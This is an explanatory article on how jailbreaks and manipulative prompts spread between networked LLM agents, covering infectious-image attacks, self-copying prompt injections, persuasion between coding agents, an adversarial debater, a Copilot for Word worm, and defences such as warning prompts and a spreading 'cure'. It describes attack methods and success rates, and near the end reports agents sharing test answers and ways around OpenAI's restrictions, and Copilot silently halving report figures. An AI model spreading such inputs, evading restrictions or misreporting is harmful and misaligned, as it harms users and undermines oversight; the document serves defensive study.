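The best-known demonstration is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a population of agents that chat in pairs about pictures. In the main experiments, every agent ran LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model that reads images as well as text. Each had its own character description, a record of its last three chats and an album of up to ten images.

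In each round, the simulation randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them up. The questioner uses a retrieval model to pick an image from its album, asks a question about it and sends both to its partner. The answerer replies and stores the image in its own album, which drops its oldest image if it is full. An image can therefore spread through ordinary chats if questioners keep picking it. It does harm if it also makes the agents produce text that the attacker chose.

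The researchers put such an image in the album of one agent among 256. When the agents' chats were varied, between 88% and 92% of the agents had produced the harmful text at least once by round 16, and over 99% had by round 24. An attacker who compromised one new agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the agents after 32 rounds. Simpler prompt injections, written as text or placed in an image, did not infect any agents.

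In a population of one million, the image reached nearly every agent in 27 to 31 rounds. Although a caption describes a single starting agent, the researchers say they placed the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. By their equation, growing from one carrier to 1,024 would have taken about 14 more rounds, even if every exposure led to infection and no agent recovered.

The attack also worked on populations running LLaVA-1.5 13B or another open model, InstructBLIP 7B. In one mixed population, half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 7B and half ran InstructBLIP 7B, and nearly all agents of both kinds became infected. The researchers had optimised the image against both models, so the experiment shows that mixing two models gives little protection against an attacker who prepares for both. It doesn't show whether an image made for one model would infect the other, and Gupta and colleagues' work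 on image jailbreaks suggests that it often wouldn't. The two models are also more alike than their names suggest, since the developers of both started from versions of Vicuna.

### The infection equation

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with three probabilities. A questioner that carries the image passes it to a clean partner with probability β, a carrier loses it in any round with probability γ, and a carrier produces the harmful text with probability α. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, then

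dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

and the share producing harmful text is p = αc. The first term counts new carriers and the second counts recoveries. The division by two is there because each pair contains two agents but only the questioner can pass the image on.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents carry the image, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the values the researchers use to illustrate the equation. A carrier questions a clean agent in about 45 of the 500 pairs (500 × 0.1 × 0.9). The image passes in 80% of these, which adds 36 carriers, while 10 of the original 100 recover, so the next round starts with 126 carriers.

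Growth slows as fewer partners without the image remain. At 750 carriers, 75 agents catch the image in each round and 75 lose it, so the number of carriers stops changing. If α is 0.95, about 71% of all agents are then producing harmful text at any time.

The share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β if β is greater than 2γ, and otherwise falls to zero. A defence can therefore stop the spread without blocking every transmission, by lowering the infection rate β or raising the recovery rate γ until β is at most 2γ. Gu and colleagues left open how to build such a defence.

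The number of rounds T that it takes one carrier among N agents to infect a share c of them is

T = 2/(β − 2γ) · [ ln N + ln( c(β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − cβ) ) ]

With the same values, the image would take about 47 rounds to reach half of a population of one million agents and about 70 rounds to reach half of a population of one billion. Making the population a thousand times larger adds only about 23 rounds, because the time grows with the logarithm of N.

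An agent loses the image only when newer ones push it out of its album, so the chance of recovery is not really constant. When the researchers cut the album from ten images to two, the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 fell from 78%–90% to 44%–56%. The smaller album only slowed the attack in this simulation, and the share still reached 90% by about round 24.

### When only some agents are susceptible

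Gu and colleagues do not work out what happens if an input affects only some of the agents, as it might in a population that runs several unrelated models. The calculation below is an extension of their equation and not a result from their paper. Let h be the share of agents that are susceptible, and suppose that the rest can neither catch the input nor pass it on. The share of susceptible agents that are still clean is then h − c, so

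dc/dt = βc(h − c)/2 − γc

When carriers are rare, the input spreads only if h is above 2γ/β. Above that threshold, the share of carriers settles at h − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 25%.

| Share susceptible (h) | Final share of carriers | Rounds for one carrier in a million to reach half the final share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 45 |
| 75% | 50% | 66 |
| 50% | 25% | 124 |
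| 30% | 5% | 541 |
| 25% or less | 0% | Dies out |

Variety among agents also protects some of the susceptible ones. When half the population is susceptible, only half of the susceptible agents become carriers, because many of their chats are with partners that can't infect them. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people in the same way. The slower spread also gives an operator more time to notice the attack.

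If five models each made up 20% of the population, an input that worked on only one of them would die out. If it worked on two, h would be 40% and the input would spread. The benefit of variety thus depends on how many model families fall to the same input, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' measure of systemic robustness is meant to capture.

The threshold also depends on how long agents remember the input. If carriers lost it in only 2% of rounds, it would spread even if just over 5% of the population were susceptible. Real agents also don't choose partners at random. A company's agents may all run one model and talk mostly to each other, so h could be close to 100% inside the company even if it is low across the internet.

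The most doubtful assumption is that resistant agents do not pass the input on. An email assistant might ignore a hidden instruction and still forward the message that contains it. Suppose that resistant agents store the content as easily as others but relay it at only a fraction q of the usual rate. Spread then requires

h + (1 − h)q > 2γ/β

If only 10% of agents are susceptible but the others relay the content a fifth as readily, the left side is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. That is above the 25% threshold, so the input spreads.

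An agent can carry a manipulative input without obeying it. In three failed attacks that Gu and colleagues examined closely, the image kept spreading quickly from album to album, but the agents that held it mostly stopped producing the exact harmful text. A population can therefore be full of carriers that seem unaffected, and a susceptible agent that joins later could still be at risk.

### Prompts that copy themselves

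An injected instruction can spread in a similar way if it tells an agent to repeat it in what the agent writes. *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested this in teams of agents and found that self-copying injections did better than ordinary ones in most scenarios. Labelling messages from other agents, combined with other defences, significantly reduced infections.

*AgentWorm* (2026) ran the test on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that run continuously, keep their settings between sessions and message each other on several services. A single message was enough to start the infection. In controlled tests across five underlying models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action, 63% of attacks succeeded. The models differed sharply in how well they resisted, but attacks through add-on skills, which agents can install from others, worked on all five.

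An agent may also spread an idea because another agent has persuaded it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams of six coding agents that shared files and could message each other. They gave one agent a system prompt that promoted a belief and told the agent to spread it. That agent could only send messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

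The AI-supremacy belief spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs spread much more widely. In one run, a team of Haiku agents took up whale conservation and began a project to record whale sounds. The share of susceptible agents therefore depends on the content as well as the model, so an operator can't rely on one measurement for every input.

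The spread also depended on which agents could contact each other. Few agents became infected when the first agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to pass the belief to the rest. The researchers had developed the messages in a team where everyone could talk to everyone, so messages designed for the more restricted network might infect more agents.

The researchers also tested chains of agents that met briefly and kept only their files between sessions. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian report on the work, four harmful instructions all survived 20 successive transfers. Some changed along the way and became better at infecting new agents than the originals. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team, was as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5 in the chain. Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction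 in its own file, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to.

The most effective defence was a paragraph in the system prompt that warned agents about self-spreading ideas and nearly stopped the spread. Xakep reports that the researchers tried over 150 variants against Haiku 4.5 with this warning, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. In the equation's terms, this one paragraph seems to have made almost every agent resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat "real but currently limited", though a longer or better-funded search might find something that gets past the warning.

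Even successive models from one developer can differ in how susceptible they are to an attack on a team of agents. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested teams of web agents against an attacker who controlled only the content of web pages. The attack made team members hand a task back and forth without finishing it, so it had no effect on an agent working alone. The input did not copy itself. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time.

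Self-copying text can spread easily through email assistants because they both read and write messages. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, sends prompts to the company's models, observes the responses and tries again. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in simulations GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models not to copy such text. If the training works, every agent that moves to the new model will benefit immediately. Warnings about monoculture tend to leave out this advantage of having many agents on one base model.

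### A cure that spreads

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tried to stop an infectious image by releasing another image that spreads faster. They used the Agent Smith simulation with LLaVA-1.5 7B agents and assumed that the defender controls only a few of them, which is more realistic than assuming a guard on every phone or vehicle in a large network.

When one of the defender's agents gives a reply that looks malicious, the agent produces a "cure" image from either the suspicious image or a harmless one. The cure leads to normal replies, and the retrieval model ranks it above the malicious image. The agent then shares the cure in ordinary chats. Infected agents that receive it start choosing it instead of the malicious image, and clean agents that receive it are protected until it drops out of their albums.

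Let ε be the probability that a cured questioner converts an infected partner, and η the probability that an infected questioner converts a cured one. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if ε is greater than η. The simplest case, in which every agent carries one image or the other, shows why. If r is the infected share,

dr/dt = −(ε − η)·r(1 − r)/2

The right side is negative whenever the cure converts agents more easily than the malicious image does. With invented values of ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2, the infected share would fall from 99% to 1% in about 46 rounds. Infected agents would do harm throughout that time, so a cure that is certain to succeed eventually can still be too slow. The general proof also assumes, for simplicity, that agents keep an unlimited chat history and never recover on their own.

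Cowpox, like the attack, depends on the agents being alike. Its cure outranks the malicious image because all the agents rank images in the same way, and in the experiments they also all ran the same language model. In a mixed population, the cure might rank first for one kind of agent but below the malicious image for another. Variety could then slow the cure as well as the infection, and the defender might need a different cure for each kind of agent.

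In the defence's published algorithm, the agents' own model inspects the replies, but it reads only the text and never sees the image. An image that manipulates an agent therefore can't directly influence the inspection, just as an attacker's message can't directly influence an output guard that reads only the reply.

### Debate with a hostile member

Mixing models carries a risk when agents influence each other's decisions, because an added model may be hostile. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the risk of mixing in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. Three agents answered mathematics or science questions, then revised their answers over several rounds after reading each other's. A hostile agent had instructions to argue confidently for a plausible wrong answer.

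The researchers first replaced one member of a panel of three Llama 3.1 70B agents. They measured how often the other two changed an answer in the first revision, and what share of those changes ended in a wrong answer. That share was 89% with three Llama agents, 35% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an honest third member, and 90% with gpt-oss-120b as a hostile one.

The hostile member did more harm than a third honest Llama agent, though these percentages make the two look similar. Agents in the all-Llama panel rarely changed their answers, so they made harmful changes at only 11% of opportunities, compared with about 40% in the panel with the hostile member (where agents changed 44% of their answers, and 90% of those changes were harmful). By the last round, the honest members were right 42% of the time in the all-Llama panel, 71% with the honest newcomer and 22% with the hostile member.

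This difference affects the advice to an operator who can't be sure the newcomer is honest. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability that the newcomer is hostile, below which adding the different model is worth the risk. Based on the share of changes that are harmful, the break-even point for this panel is about 98%, which would justify accepting a newcomer that is almost certainly hostile. Based on final accuracy, an honest newcomer adds 29 points and a hostile one subtracts 20, so the break-even point is 29/49, or about 59%. Mixing still looks worthwhile if most available models are honest, but the margin is much smaller.

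The second experiment began with a panel that included one hostile member, with every member running the same model. The researchers then replaced one of the honest members with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the share of questions that at least one honest member had wrong at the end, out of those that all honest members had right at the start.

| Original model and questions | No hostile member | Hostile member, same model throughout | Hostile member, one honest member replaced |
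|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement helped in all three cases. On the two sets of mathematics questions, the mixed panel with a hostile member lost fewer correct answers than the original panel without one. In *Agent Smith*'s terms, the different model made a bad answer less likely to spread and could also bring agents back to the right answer.

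It is less clear that the different base model caused the improvement. The experiment did not compare gpt-oss-120b with an equally able replacement from the original family, and a model that is better at math might help whatever its base model. The score for the panel with the replacement also includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so part of the improvement may come from counting an agent that is harder to mislead. The same uncertainty affected comparisons between guards with different base models.

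The hostile agent was also a fairly simple attacker. It argued for wrong answers to questions that its partners could check for themselves, and it did not try to make them pass on its instructions. A mixed panel might do worse on questions that its members can't check by calculation, or against several hostile members working together.

### Cases outside the laboratory

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the threats it studies, including jailbreaks that spread through networks of agents, as "not yet widely observed in practice". Since then, a researcher has shown a self-copying prompt working in a widely used commercial product.

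Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that a Word document containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy those instructions into a new document. The new document could then infect others, even after someone deleted the first. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot also halved the financial figures in a report during his demonstration without alerting the user.

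Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026. An April update blocked his original prompt, but a reworded version worked. In July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but iTnews reports that Måløy had defeated that fix by the next day, using GPT-5.6. Switching to a newer model from the same developer was evidently not enough. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Måløy published his findings after 144 days with no fix in place, but withheld the text of the prompt.

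This was only a demonstration. Each new infection requires someone to use Copilot to draft from an infected document, so the attack would probably spread more slowly than the image did among constantly chatting agents. However, an infected document can stay on a shared drive for years, and this slow recovery lets an input persist even if it rarely infects anything.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, may be less suited to rapid spread than its size and connectivity suggest. It had reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites one study that classified 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful and another that found nearly all active agents connected within a day. But the second study also found that agents mostly broadcast their own posts and replied to each other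 much less than people do on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly suggests that the activity may only superficially imitate human conversation.

These figures don't establish that manipulative inputs spread on Moltbook. A harmful post may contain nothing that makes other agents repeat it, and linked agents may ignore each other's posts. It is also hard to tell who was behind a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. One person could therefore have posted the same text from many accounts, without it spreading from agent to agent.

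Agents have also influenced each other without any outside attacker. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, probably during internal tests of their hacking abilities. They shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

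The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began inside OpenAI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it arose in an evaluation whose instructions to the models were to pursue advanced exploitation, so the instruction to attack came from the test rather than from an outsider's input.
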